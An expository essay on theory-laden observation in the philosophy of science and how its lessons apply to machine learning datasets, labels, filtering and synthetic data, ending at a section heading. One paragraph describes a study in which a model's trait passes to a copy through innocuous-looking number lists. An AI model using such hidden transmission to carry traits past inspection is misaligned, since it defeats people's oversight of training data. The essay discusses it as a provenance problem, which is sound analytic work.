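# Theory-laden observation in machine learning: what training data and reward signals presuppose

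## What it means for observation to depend on theory

An observation is theory-laden when prior assumptions about the subject shape what an observer records, how the observer describes it, or how anyone later interprets it. The idea took its present form in the philosophy of science around 1960, chiefly in the work of Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend. They were arguing against logical empiricism, an earlier school that hoped to test every scientific theory against plain reports of observation that did not depend on any theory. The same idea applies to machine learning, in which a computer program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples or scores. People choose the examples, write the answers that go with them and design the scores, so the program learns from material that already reflects their assumptions. Whether it can discover something its designers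 did not assume depends on how those assumptions affect what it learns, and philosophers have long debated the same question about scientists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) explains that a clinical thermometer's reading is evidence about a patient's temperature only if certain claims about thermometers of that kind, used in that way, are true. The nurse who takes the reading may never have heard of these claims, but its value as evidence still depends on them. All observation is theory-laden in this sense, and this is usually harmless. Without some background knowledge, nobody could recognise a number in a notebook as a temperature. Problems arise when the assumption is false or is the very thing in dispute. The kind of problem depends on whether the assumption affects what people perceive and attend to, what the words in their reports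 mean, or how they test a theory with instruments whose readings presuppose that theory.

### Perceiving and attending

The phrase "theory-laden" comes from Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958, reprinted in 1965), which imagines Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn from a hill. Kepler held that the earth moves around a fixed sun, and Brahe that the sun moves around a fixed earth. Hanson argued that having the same image on their retinas doesn't mean they see the same thing, because a retinal image is a physical state and seeing is an experience. A drugged or distracted man can have the image and fail to see the sun.

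Hanson held that an observer's knowledge organises the experience of seeing. On a rival account, Kepler and Tycho Brahe have the same experience when they watch the sunrise, of a bright disc between a patch of green and a patch of blue, and interpret it differently afterwards. Hanson replied with drawings that reverse as one looks at them, such as the outline cube that appears now from above and now from below. The drawing stays the same, and two people who see it differently may draw identical copies. Yet the viewer's experience is organised differently after the reversal, without a separate step of taking in the lines and then interpreting them. A historian can be halfway through interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a cube as seen from above.

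Hanson described that knowledge as a set of expectations. To see an X-ray tube is to see that it would smash if it fell on stone and that its metal target will get extremely hot. A baby looking at the same object sees none of this. At dawn, Tycho sees that the sun has begun its daily circuit, while Kepler sees that the earth is turning him back towards a stationary sun. Hanson always granted that in a more basic sense the two men see the same thing, since otherwise they would have nothing to disagree about, and he thought that Tycho could recognise a drawing of Kepler's dawn as a drawing of his own. His argument concerns the concept of seeing and does not establish how strongly, or for how long, a belief can alter an experience.

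In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn looked to psychology for evidence of that sort. A paradigm, in his usage, is the theory, standard problems, instruments and procedures that a scientific community takes for granted, and he suspected that scientists with different paradigms see different things when they look at the same apparatus. He drew on an experiment from Bruner and Postman's *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949). They showed playing cards to 28 students in a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a fraction of a second. Each student saw five cards, of which between one and four had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times at 10 milliseconds, then three times at each of a series of longer exposures up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

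On average the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but after a full second they had recognised only 89.7 per cent of the trick cards. All but one of the 28 students at some point mistook a trick card for an ordinary one, calling a red six of spades the six of hearts or simply the six of spades, often with complete assurance. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. The expectation weakened with experience. Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already recognised one trick card, and 84 if they had seen two or three. Practice on normal cards brought no such improvement, so familiarity with the device cannot be the main explanation.

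Kuhn based a model of scientific discovery on these results. In his model, scientists at first see only what they expect, even in circumstances where they will later see something odd. They then sense that something is wrong, and finally adjust their categories until they expect the oddity. Kuhn also argued that expectation helps scientists notice anomalies. "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm," he wrote, because only someone who knows precisely what should happen can recognise that it has not happened.

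The card experiment provides weaker support than Kuhn suggested. Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, point out that a student who says "six of hearts" may have seen a red spade and misjudged it, in which case expectation affected the judgement but not the experience. Half the students, however, described the red spades and clubs in compromise colours, such as purple, rusty black or "black in red light", while only 15 per cent did so for normal red cards with the same paint. This counts a little against Siegel and Silins, because a wrong guess about the suit would not obviously produce purple. But a later re-examination by Horner and Tung (2011), *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*, reached results they call inconsistent with "resistance to incongruities", and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome for *On the Perception of Incongruity* as mixed, so it is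 safer not to rely on the claim that people actively resist the unexpected.

There is a stronger case that theory affects what observers attend to. Kuhn asked what Galileo and a follower of Aristotle would each have measured if they had watched the same stone swinging on a string. The Aristotelian regards the swing as a fall that the string obstructs, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, he would record the stone's weight, the height to which it was raised and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo regards it as constrained motion in a circle, so he would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. This is a thought experiment, since no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments exist. But nobody could derive the law that the time of a small swing depends on the length of the string from the Aristotelian's measurements, because they include neither quantity.

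A student shown a trick card can look at it again, but a reader of old notes has only what the observer thought worth writing down. Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes of falling drops from 1875, drew what he saw by the light of a flash, and the splashes in his published drawings were symmetrical. When he began photographing splashes in 1894, they came out ragged. He went back to his drawings and found that he had drawn ragged splashes too, but had set them aside as accidents. His assumption that splashes were symmetrical had determined which drawings he published, and he could correct the selection because he had kept the ones he rejected.

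### What the words of a report mean

Two people can perceive the same event and attend to the same features of it, yet mean different things when they report it. Kuhn thought this was common between paradigms. A chemist who believes that heat is a fluid and a physicist who believes that it is the motion of molecules may both write that the temperature rose, but each means something by it that the other would deny. This also happens routinely in medicine. Looking at the same child, one doctor may report red spots, another the symptoms of measles and a third a case of measles. The third report assumes far more medical theory than the first.

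How much damage this does depends on whether any part of the report survives a change of theory, and often some part does. Joseph Priestley believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, and he taught Antoine Lavoisier a way to measure how much of it a gas contained. The method was to run the gas into a graduated tube over water, add nitric oxide and note how far the water level changed. Lavoisier later gave up phlogiston and took the same change to measure free oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he kept reporting the same water levels as Priestley. The two men disagreed about what they were measuring, but either could have used the other's notebook because it contained water levels. If Priestley had written only "rich in phlogiston" or "poor in phlogiston", Lavoisier would have had much less to work with.

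### Testing a theory with instruments that assume it

The same chemical test misled both Priestley and Lavoisier in a different way. Kuhn relates that in the standard test, the chemist mixed two volumes of the unknown gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Chemists knew from long experience that common air left one volume and that any other known gas left more. Oxygen left close to one volume, so both men took their new gas for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing was left. Both men had read their measurements correctly, but the standard procedure was based on the assumption that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

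The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general form of this difficulty in the early 1900s. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that a physiologist who cuts a nerve to see which movements cease can set aside his theory of nerves and record what happens. A physicist cannot set theory aside, because he needs it to adjust his instruments and interpret their readings. The physiologist also needs theory when he uses a thermometer, but that theory comes from physics.

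Suppose that H is the hypothesis under test and O the observation that it leads one to expect. H alone almost never implies O. One also needs auxiliary assumptions, background claims without which no testable prediction follows, for example that the instrument works. Call these A. Then:

(H ∧ A) → O  (if H and A are both true, O will occur)

¬O  (O does not occur)

therefore ¬(H ∧ A), which is the same as ¬H ∨ ¬A  (H is false, or A is false, or both)

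In practice A is a long list, A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ, so the failed prediction implies only that at least one of n + 1 claims is false, not which one.

Duhem's main example came from optics. Franz Neumann had proposed that in polarised light, whose vibrations all lie in one plane, the vibration is parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees and crossing the incoming beam should produce alternating light and dark bands. He looked for the bands, did not find them and declared Neumann refuted. But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of periodic vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate shows that intensity. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's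 proposition by using average potential energy, instead of kinetic energy, as the measure of intensity. Duhem compared the physicist in this position to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from the state of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem thought that when scientists blame one claim for a failed prediction, their verdict is exactly as justified as their confidence in the claims they spare. For example, say a physicist gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and the auxiliary assumptions about equipment and background theory a probability of 0.99, and treats the two as independent. She thinks the prediction can't fail if both are true, and that failure is equally likely in every other case. After the failure, the probability that the hypothesis is false is 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99, and the probability that an auxiliary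 assumption is false is about 0.02. A colleague who starts with the two probabilities reversed will be just as confident that the equipment or the background theory is at fault.

Astronomers made this choice twice in the nineteenth century and were right only once. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed measurably from its calculated path. The hypothesis being tested was Newton's law of gravitation, and one auxiliary assumption was that no unknown body was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law, dropped that assumption, and calculated where another planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had given and found Neptune within one degree of it.

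Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point at which its orbit comes closest to the sun moves forward over time, and later measurements showed that it moves 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 he again proposed unseen matter, this time near the sun. Other astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan, and several reported seeing it, but no sighting held up. This time the law was wrong, not the auxiliary assumption. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity, with no extra planet. Le Verrier's reasoning was the same in both cases. Further observation could distinguish them because each revised assumption placed a body in a certain part of the sky, where people could look for it.

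Willard Van Orman Quine, an American logician, extended Duhem's claim from physics and the sciences that borrow its instruments to everything a person believes, including logic and mathematics. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that one can keep any belief despite a conflicting observation by changing enough other beliefs, and that no belief is immune from revision. Because the two positions differ, Gillies distinguishes a Duhem thesis from a Quine thesis in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, although the label "Duhem–Quine thesis" remains in general use.

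Quine's followers applied the point to meaning. *Observation Reconsidered* (Fodor 1984) attributes to them the view that a theory is a network and each sentence gets its meaning from its place in the whole. Two people whose theories differ at any point would then mean different things by every sentence, and even "white" could change its meaning if the surrounding beliefs changed. Fodor rejected this view and thought it more sensible to say that "white" means what it does because of its connection with white things. A word can have that kind of connection independently of the theory its user holds.

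This predicament, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses, is called underdetermination. Larry Laudan objected that the word covers both a harmless truth, that logic alone never forces a scientist to give up one particular claim, and a dramatic falsehood, that every choice is therefore equally reasonable. Laudan seems right. After astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, nobody could reasonably have gone on treating it as a mere device for saving Newton's theory. But the harmless version still has consequences for anyone who has only a failed prediction and no further observations to help explain it.

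### When an assumption leaves the result open

Fodor's main disagreement was with Hanson and Kuhn, about perception. His example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. On the usual explanation, the visual system treats the figures as corners of solid objects, one nearer than the other, and corrects for the distance. Background assumptions would then be altering what people see, as theory-ladenness suggests, but someone who has measured the lines and knows the explanation still sees them as unequal. Perception evidently uses some assumptions and ignores others, including some that the perceiver is quite certain of.

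Fodor concluded that his opponents had confused the claim that perception involves inference with the claim that it has access to everything the perceiver believes. The first may well be true, but the second does not follow from it. He proposed that perception works through modules, mechanisms that draw inferences from a small stock of assumptions and have no access to the perceiver's other beliefs. If astronomical theory lies outside that stock, Tycho and Kepler can have the same experience of the dawn, and either can see that a prediction he is fond of has failed. Fodor also thought that Hanson should have tried to explain why scientists agree so often, since controversy is unsurprising when the evidence fits so many theories. Shared perception is part of the explanation for that agreement.

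In defending this view, Fodor conceded that people use everything they know when deciding what to believe, even if not all of it affects how things look to them. He also conceded that training may change perception, within limits, and that what a scientist calls an observation, such as a crater on Venus seen through a telescope, depends on the theory of the telescope. His defence therefore answers Hanson's argument about eyes but not Duhem's argument about instruments. Duhem's argument matters a great deal for machine learning, because a learning system receives only what instruments and people have already processed.

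The 1874 transit of Venus gives better grounds for thinking that observers can be surprised. Before the planet crossed the face of the sun, observers trained hard on models to spot the "black drop", a distortion of the planet's image, but Siegel and Silins report that most of them then failed to see it. Expectation does sometimes produce false reports, but colleagues can often catch them without first agreeing on the theory. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna reported faint flashes on a screen, a sign that certain elements were disintegrating under bombardment, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants in Cambridge saw none. James Chadwick went to Vienna and had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched the apparatus between normal running and a setup that let no particles reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, and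 everyone involved, including Pettersson's side, could see that the reports were unreliable.

Even when a measurement presupposes a theory, its result may still be open. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes an example from Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny drops of oil by balancing the pull of an electric field against their weight. He assumed that charge comes in whole units and that every electron carries the same one, e, so each drop should have a charge of e, 2e, 3e and so on. The assumption gave him a reason to make the measurements and a vocabulary for reporting them, but it did not guarantee that the charges would be multiples of any unit. They could have been spread evenly over the scale, which would have been evidence against his assumption.

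Millikan wrote "Publish" in his notebook beside the second drop of 16 April 1912, having judged that the run had gone well. Then he calculated e from it, found the value out of line with the others, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the drop or a reason for leaving it out. According to Niaz, in *The Oil Drop Experiment*, selecting suitable drops makes the experiment difficult even today, and physicists accepted Millikan's value only after a bitter dispute with Felix Ehrenhaft, who claimed to have found charges smaller than e. The design of the experiment allowed results that disagreed with the expected value, but a habit of discarding such results would have removed that possibility. One discarded drop is not enough to show that Millikan had this habit, but it does show that one has to examine each step of an experiment separately.

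The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 is a harder case because the experimenters' assumption was itself later disputed. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along perpendicular arms and reunited them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Physicists then believed that light travels at a speed c through a stationary medium, the aether. If the earth moves through the aether at speed v, a round trip takes slightly longer along the arm that points in the direction of motion. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees exchanges the arms and should shift the pattern by about 2Lv²/(λc²) fringes, where L is the length of an arm and λ the wavelength of the light. Michelson and Morley expected a shift of about 0.4 of a fringe and found nothing close to it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the aether by supposing that an arm pointing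 along the motion shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), just enough to cancel the expected shift.

To predict the shift, one needs a value for L, and to measure L one has to assume either that the arms shrink or that they do not. Ronald Laymon argued in 1988, in an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, that the choice made no practical difference. With v at about a ten-thousandth of c, shrinkage changes the measured value of L by roughly one part in 200 million, and so changes the prediction of 0.4 of a fringe by far less than anyone could detect. Michelson assumed no contraction when he determined the length of the arms. Morley and Dayton Miller did the same some years later, even though they were testing for contraction. The assumption did not determine whether the fringes would move in either experiment.

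These cases supply a test for any assumption that goes into an instrument, a dataset or a score. The assumption fixes only the question and its vocabulary, and not the answer, if people could keep making it and still obtain, and notice, more than one result. Millikan's belief in a unit of charge passes this test. The standard recipe for testing air fails, because oxygen and common air gave nearly the same reading and repeating the recipe would not have told them apart. The Aristotelian's notebook fails for any question about the time of a swing. Physicists who detect gravitational waves have to apply the same test to their own methods, since they use general relativity to extract the signals with which they would like to check that theory.

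Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, draw a related distinction in terms of Bayesian statistics, where a learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. They treat a theory as a limit on which models the learner may consider, not as the learner's prior. The difference matters because a learner can come to accept a hypothesis with a low prior if it sees enough evidence, but no amount of evidence will lead it to a hypothesis it cannot represent.

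In machine learning, *training data* are the recorded examples from which a program, called the *model*, learns. A *label* is the answer attached to an example, such as "tumour" for a particular scan, and the model learns to reproduce it. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. When nobody can write down the right answers in advance, designers instead score the system's behaviour, and this score is called the *reward*. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and training adjusts it to increase the reward. Training data, labels and rewards play the part of observation, the model or policy plays the part of the hypothesis, and the loss measures the disagreement between them.

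## How assumptions enter a training set

*What Counts as Scientific Data?* (Leonelli, 2015) points out that people have to make data, even though the word is Latin for "what is given". Photographs of a bison herd depend on the camera, where the photographer stood and what the photographer found interesting. Before training a model, people similarly decide what to record, whom or what to include, how to encode the results, which answer to attach to each example and what to discard. They may also fill gaps with the output of other models. Each decision rests on an assumption, and a later user who rejects the assumption can reverse only some of these decisions.

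### What people record, and about whom

Many American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The software calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left out race. A claim exists only if a patient saw a provider and the provider sent a bill. If nobody noticed a patient's high blood pressure, the claims do not include it, and later analysis of the claims cannot recover it.

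Researchers can sometimes recover information that a study left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American research on whether low-risk parents are safer giving birth at home or in hospital. Studies that found home births less safe typically counted deaths, which are rare in both settings, and left out caesarean sections and episiotomies (surgical cuts made during birth), which are relatively common in hospitals. A researcher who regards these as harms can find them in medical records and include them. Survey data are harder to correct. If researchers assume that divorce is bad for families and ask only about its bad effects, nobody can later learn from the answers whether it improved anyone's life.

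Choosing whom to include raises a similar difficulty. If a group makes up a share p of the population but q of the sample, an analyst can give each of its members a weight of p/q. A group that forms 20 per cent of the population and 5 per cent of the sample gets a weight of 4. This works only if the people in the sample resemble those outside it, and it fails when q is zero. All the patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues studied had health insurance, so no weighting of their records would show how the software treats uninsured people.

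### How people encode what they record

Ancient Chinese astronomers classified new objects in the sky as guest stars, bushy stars or broom stars. Modern astronomers would like to find supernovae (exploding stars) in these records, but Boyd's *Evidence Enriched* explains that the old categories do not match modern ones. Broom stars had tails, so they were comets. The term "guest star" covers several well-known new stars, but more than 20 records describe guest stars that moved, and some of these may also have been comets. The term alone is not enough to tell new stars from comets, but astronomers can separate them when the record also mentions motion or how long the object stayed visible.

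Numbers can lose information in the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions, so a mild case counted as much as a severe one. Because they also had laboratory results, they could compare the count with patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, which someone who had only the totals could not do.

Encoding often requires a scientific model as well. Bokulich, in *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, distinguishes seven ways in which models enter data: conversion, correction, scaling, fusion, interpolation, assimilation and synthetic data. Conversion turns what an instrument measures into the quantity of interest. To find the depth of a reservoir, geologists send a sound underground and time its echo. If sound travelled through the ground at a single speed v, an echo that took time t would mean a depth of vt/2.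 A two-second echo would then mean 2,000 metres if the speed were 2,000 metres a second, but 2,500 metres if it were 2,500. In fact the speed differs between layers of ground, so geologists first build a three-dimensional model of the rock, partly from boreholes. Someone who has the echo times can redo the conversion with a better model, but someone who has only the depths must first find out which speeds the geologists assumed.

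Correction means subtracting unwanted influences. Geologists look for faults by measuring tiny differences in gravity, but gravity also varies with latitude, by up to 5,000 milligals, and nearby hills can add tens more. Scaling adapts measurements to a question at another scale, as when hydrologists use small sediment cores to estimate how water moves through an aquifer covering hundreds of square kilometres. Fusion combines different kinds of evidence. To build a single timeline from rocks at many sites, geologists fix the positions of volcanic ash layers, which they can date by radioactivity, but let each fossil species span more time than its known fossils do, because the oldest fossil found is unlikely to be the first of its kind.

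Bokulich mainly argues that such processing often makes data more accurate. Uncorrected gravity readings are useless for finding faults. Bokulich also cites a conflict between climate models and early satellite and weather-balloon data, which came up at a US congressional hearing in 2011. The models turned out to be mostly right and the early data mostly wrong. Bokulich grants that bad processing can introduce errors, so one has to judge each case on its details. It is therefore more useful to know which assumptions went into a dataset, and to be able to change them, than to try to remove them all.

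### How a concept becomes a label

The hospitals in the 2019 study wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need, and the software's developers assumed that future costs would indicate need. The developers therefore labelled each patient with the total cost of that patient's medical care in the following year. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker people cost more on average, and it was standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind.

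Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease.

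The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers mention possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

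A simplified example shows how the label produces this gap. Suppose that two groups have equal need, but the health system spends 1,000 per unit of need on the first group and 600 on the second. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least 8,000. Then the need required for admission is:

first group: 8,000 / 1,000 = 8

second group: 8,000 / 600 ≈ 13.3

A member of the second group with a need of 12 costs 7,200 and stays out, while a member of the first group with a need of 8 gets in.

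Training on more patients would not change this. Suppose that training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted cost f(x) and the actual cost C, where x stands for the patient's inputs. For patients with the same inputs, the expected loss is:

E[(C − f(x))² | x] = Var(C | x) + (E[C | x] − f(x))²

The first term is the variation in cost among such patients, which no prediction can reduce. The second is zero when f(x) equals E[C | x], the expected cost given the inputs. More examples bring a sufficiently flexible model closer to that value, even when it differs from the patients' expected need. More data does help with random errors in the labels. If each label were the patient's need plus an error that averaged zero for every kind of patient, the expected label would equal the expected need. A shortfall in spending on one group doesn't average out this way, so more data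 doesn't correct it.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve the problem either. In the example, a person from the first group with a need of 8 and a person from the second with a need of 13.3 may both have run up bills of 8,000 last year. If past bills are the main input, the model receives the same information about both. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that predicting costs accurately "necessarily means being racially biased on health". The belief that cost indicates need is a theoretical preconception, and researchers cannot test it with records that contain only costs. This is a problem for the advocates of data-driven research who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data*, have announced "the end of theory", meaning that researchers with enough data could find patterns without starting from such preconceptions.

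Changing the label helps. The researchers trained three new predictors on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
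| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors captured broadly similar shares of cost and illness, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one to another. But the Black share of the high-risk group was nearly twice as large with the last predictor as with the first. Doctors' decisions changed the Black share much less. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. Within each band of scores, picking patients at random would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent.

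The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The manufacturer could make this change because it had data on illness as well as bills. The new label kept the hospitals' assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. It also relied on diagnoses, which require a visit to a doctor. Black patients in the hospital sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients although they were sicker, so the true gap in health may be larger than the measured one.

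Even when everyone accepts the concept behind a label, someone has to decide which cases it covers. Toxicologists who examine slides of rat liver must decide whether a borderline growth counts as malignant, and that decision affects how dangerous a chemical appears. If the laboratory keeps the slides, other toxicologists can label them again under a stricter or looser rule. People make similar choices when they judge which of two chatbot answers is better.

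Some labels are mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag doubtful labels and paid people to review the flagged examples. The reviewers confirmed about half of them as errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are minimum figures because the reviewers saw only the flagged examples. Anyone who has the photographs can correct the labels, and the corrections matter for comparing models. On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, smaller models tended to match the corrected labels better than larger ones did, perhaps because the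 larger ones had learned to reproduce patterns in the mistakes.

### What filters remove and other models add

Data that a filter rejects before storage is lost permanently, as when detectors discard most particle collisions within moments. Developers of language models usually filter text they have already collected, so they can reverse the decision if they keep the original and can afford to train again. People who receive only the finished model can't do this because they don't have the original text.

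*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how filtering training data affects what a model knows. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, with and without documents on biology that might help someone build a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject, with no noticeable loss on unrelated ones. The effect persisted through further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. But the filtered models could still reason with dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The filter designers' judgement of which documents were dangerous therefore determined what the models could answer unaided.

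People also add data that nobody observed. Interpolation, in Bokulich's list, means estimating values between the places where someone took a measurement, usually on the assumption that nearby places are alike. Prospectors use it to draw magnetic maps that reveal iron ore, although a small deposit between two measuring points may leave no trace on a smooth map. Assimilation combines measurements with a model's forecast and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In the simplest case, a measurement m with standard error s and a forecast g with standard error u give the estimate:

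(m/s² + g/u²) / (1/s² + 1/u²)

If instruments on a volcano show that the ground has risen 10 millimetres, with an error of 2, and a model predicts 6, with an error of 1, weighting each value by the inverse square of its error gives a combined estimate of 6.8. Forecasters who understate the model's error will therefore get estimates close to the model's prediction whatever the instruments show. If they store the measurement and the prediction separately, someone else can repeat the calculation with a more realistic error.

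Synthetic data come entirely from a model. Bokulich values them for testing because their makers know the right answer. Palaeontologists, for instance, can simulate a history of life, delete most of the simulated fossils the way real ones are lost, and check whether their methods recover the original diversity. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on real fossils, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will. Bokulich adds that users must know which of their data come from observation and which from simulation.

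This advice has become more pressing now that developers train language models on text from other language models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The original model had named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time, and the copy did so more than 60 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the lists contained statistical patterns specific to the first model rather than a hidden message about owls. Nobody could have spotted the problem by inspecting the numbers, but a later user with a record of which model had written them would at least have known where to look.

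### Reusing data under new assumptions

Leonelli defines data as anything that people treat as possible evidence for some claim and can pass on to others. The Royal Society had defined data as numbers, characters or images that "designate an attribute of a phenomenon". Leonelli objects that researchers often collect data before they know what phenomenon the data concern, and that one dataset can serve as evidence about several phenomena. Data also change as people share them. Biologists store the same DNA sequence in different file formats, for example, and the format affects where the sequence can be shared next and what others can do with it. On this view, a dataset that was adequate for its first purpose may be inadequate for the next, as when hospital bills, which are good evidence of what an insurer will pay, are used to determine who is ill.

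People often use datasets that others made. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can make it hard to judge data by their fitness for a purpose. The problem is familiar in machine learning, where a developer may download a labelled dataset without knowing what instructions the labellers received.

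Boyd proposes that scientists treat the history of a result as part of the evidence. They should keep the original records, the product of each processing step, and background information about how the data were collected and processed. For a volcanic rock, this includes where, when and in what weather someone picked it up, which instrument dated it, and what corrections were applied. A later user who rejects an assumption can then return to the last step before it entered and reprocess the data from there. For the hospital software, that meant going back from costs to diagnoses and laboratory results.

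Keeping the history also helps reconcile results that seem to contradict each other. Edwin Hubble estimated the expansion rate of the universe at roughly 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years), while a figure from the Planck satellite is about 68. Each result, stated in full, has the form "if these assumptions hold, the rate is this", so an astronomer can accept both statements while rejecting some of Hubble's assumptions. Boyd admits that the method is limited because nobody can go back further than the earliest surviving record.

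Boyd also criticises Leonelli for writing that databases "free" data from their original context, because data lose their value as evidence if nobody can trace their origin. The dispute is largely about wording, since Leonelli means that researchers can browse a database without studying the origin of every entry, and agrees that they need to know an entry's origin before they rely on it.

Data can be used for purposes very different from their original one, as Babylonian eclipse records have been. Babylonian observers recorded eclipses to make astrological predictions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and also to predict future eclipses, according to *Measurement of the Earth's rotation* (Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk, 2016). They measured the time between sunrise or sunset and an eclipse, probably with a water clock, and wrote it on clay tablets. They usually rounded the timings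 to 20 or 40 minutes until about 560 BC, and to four minutes after that. Fewer than a tenth of the tablets survive, but Stephenson and colleagues could still use more than 180 timings to measure the Earth's rotation.

The timings are useful because the tides slow the earth's rotation and lengthen the day. If the day grows by r seconds per century, then over T centuries the earth falls behind a regular clock by ½ × r × 36,525 × T² seconds, where 36,525 is the number of days in a century. The modern standard day matches the average day of about 1820, so T is about 25.2 for an eclipse in 700 BC. Calculations from tides alone predict that the day grows by 2.3 milliseconds per century, which would put the earth about 7.4 hours behind. Stephenson and colleagues used the ancient and later records together and found a growth of 1.8 milliseconds per century, or about 5.8 hours. The difference of more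 than an hour and a half is much larger than the rounding in the Babylonian timings, so something other than the tides must be partly offsetting the slowdown. One candidate is the slow rise of land that ice sheets once pressed down.

Astrology gave the Babylonians a reason to watch eclipses, but it did not determine when the eclipses began. Stephenson and colleagues were more worried about an assumption that modern scholars had introduced. Scholars can restore a missing date on a damaged tablet by working out which eclipse the tablet describes. To do that, they must assume how far the earth's rotation had fallen behind, which is the quantity the timings are meant to measure. Stephenson and colleagues therefore left out isolated records dated this way, including one assigned to 10 BC.

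## What a learning algorithm assumes before it sees any data

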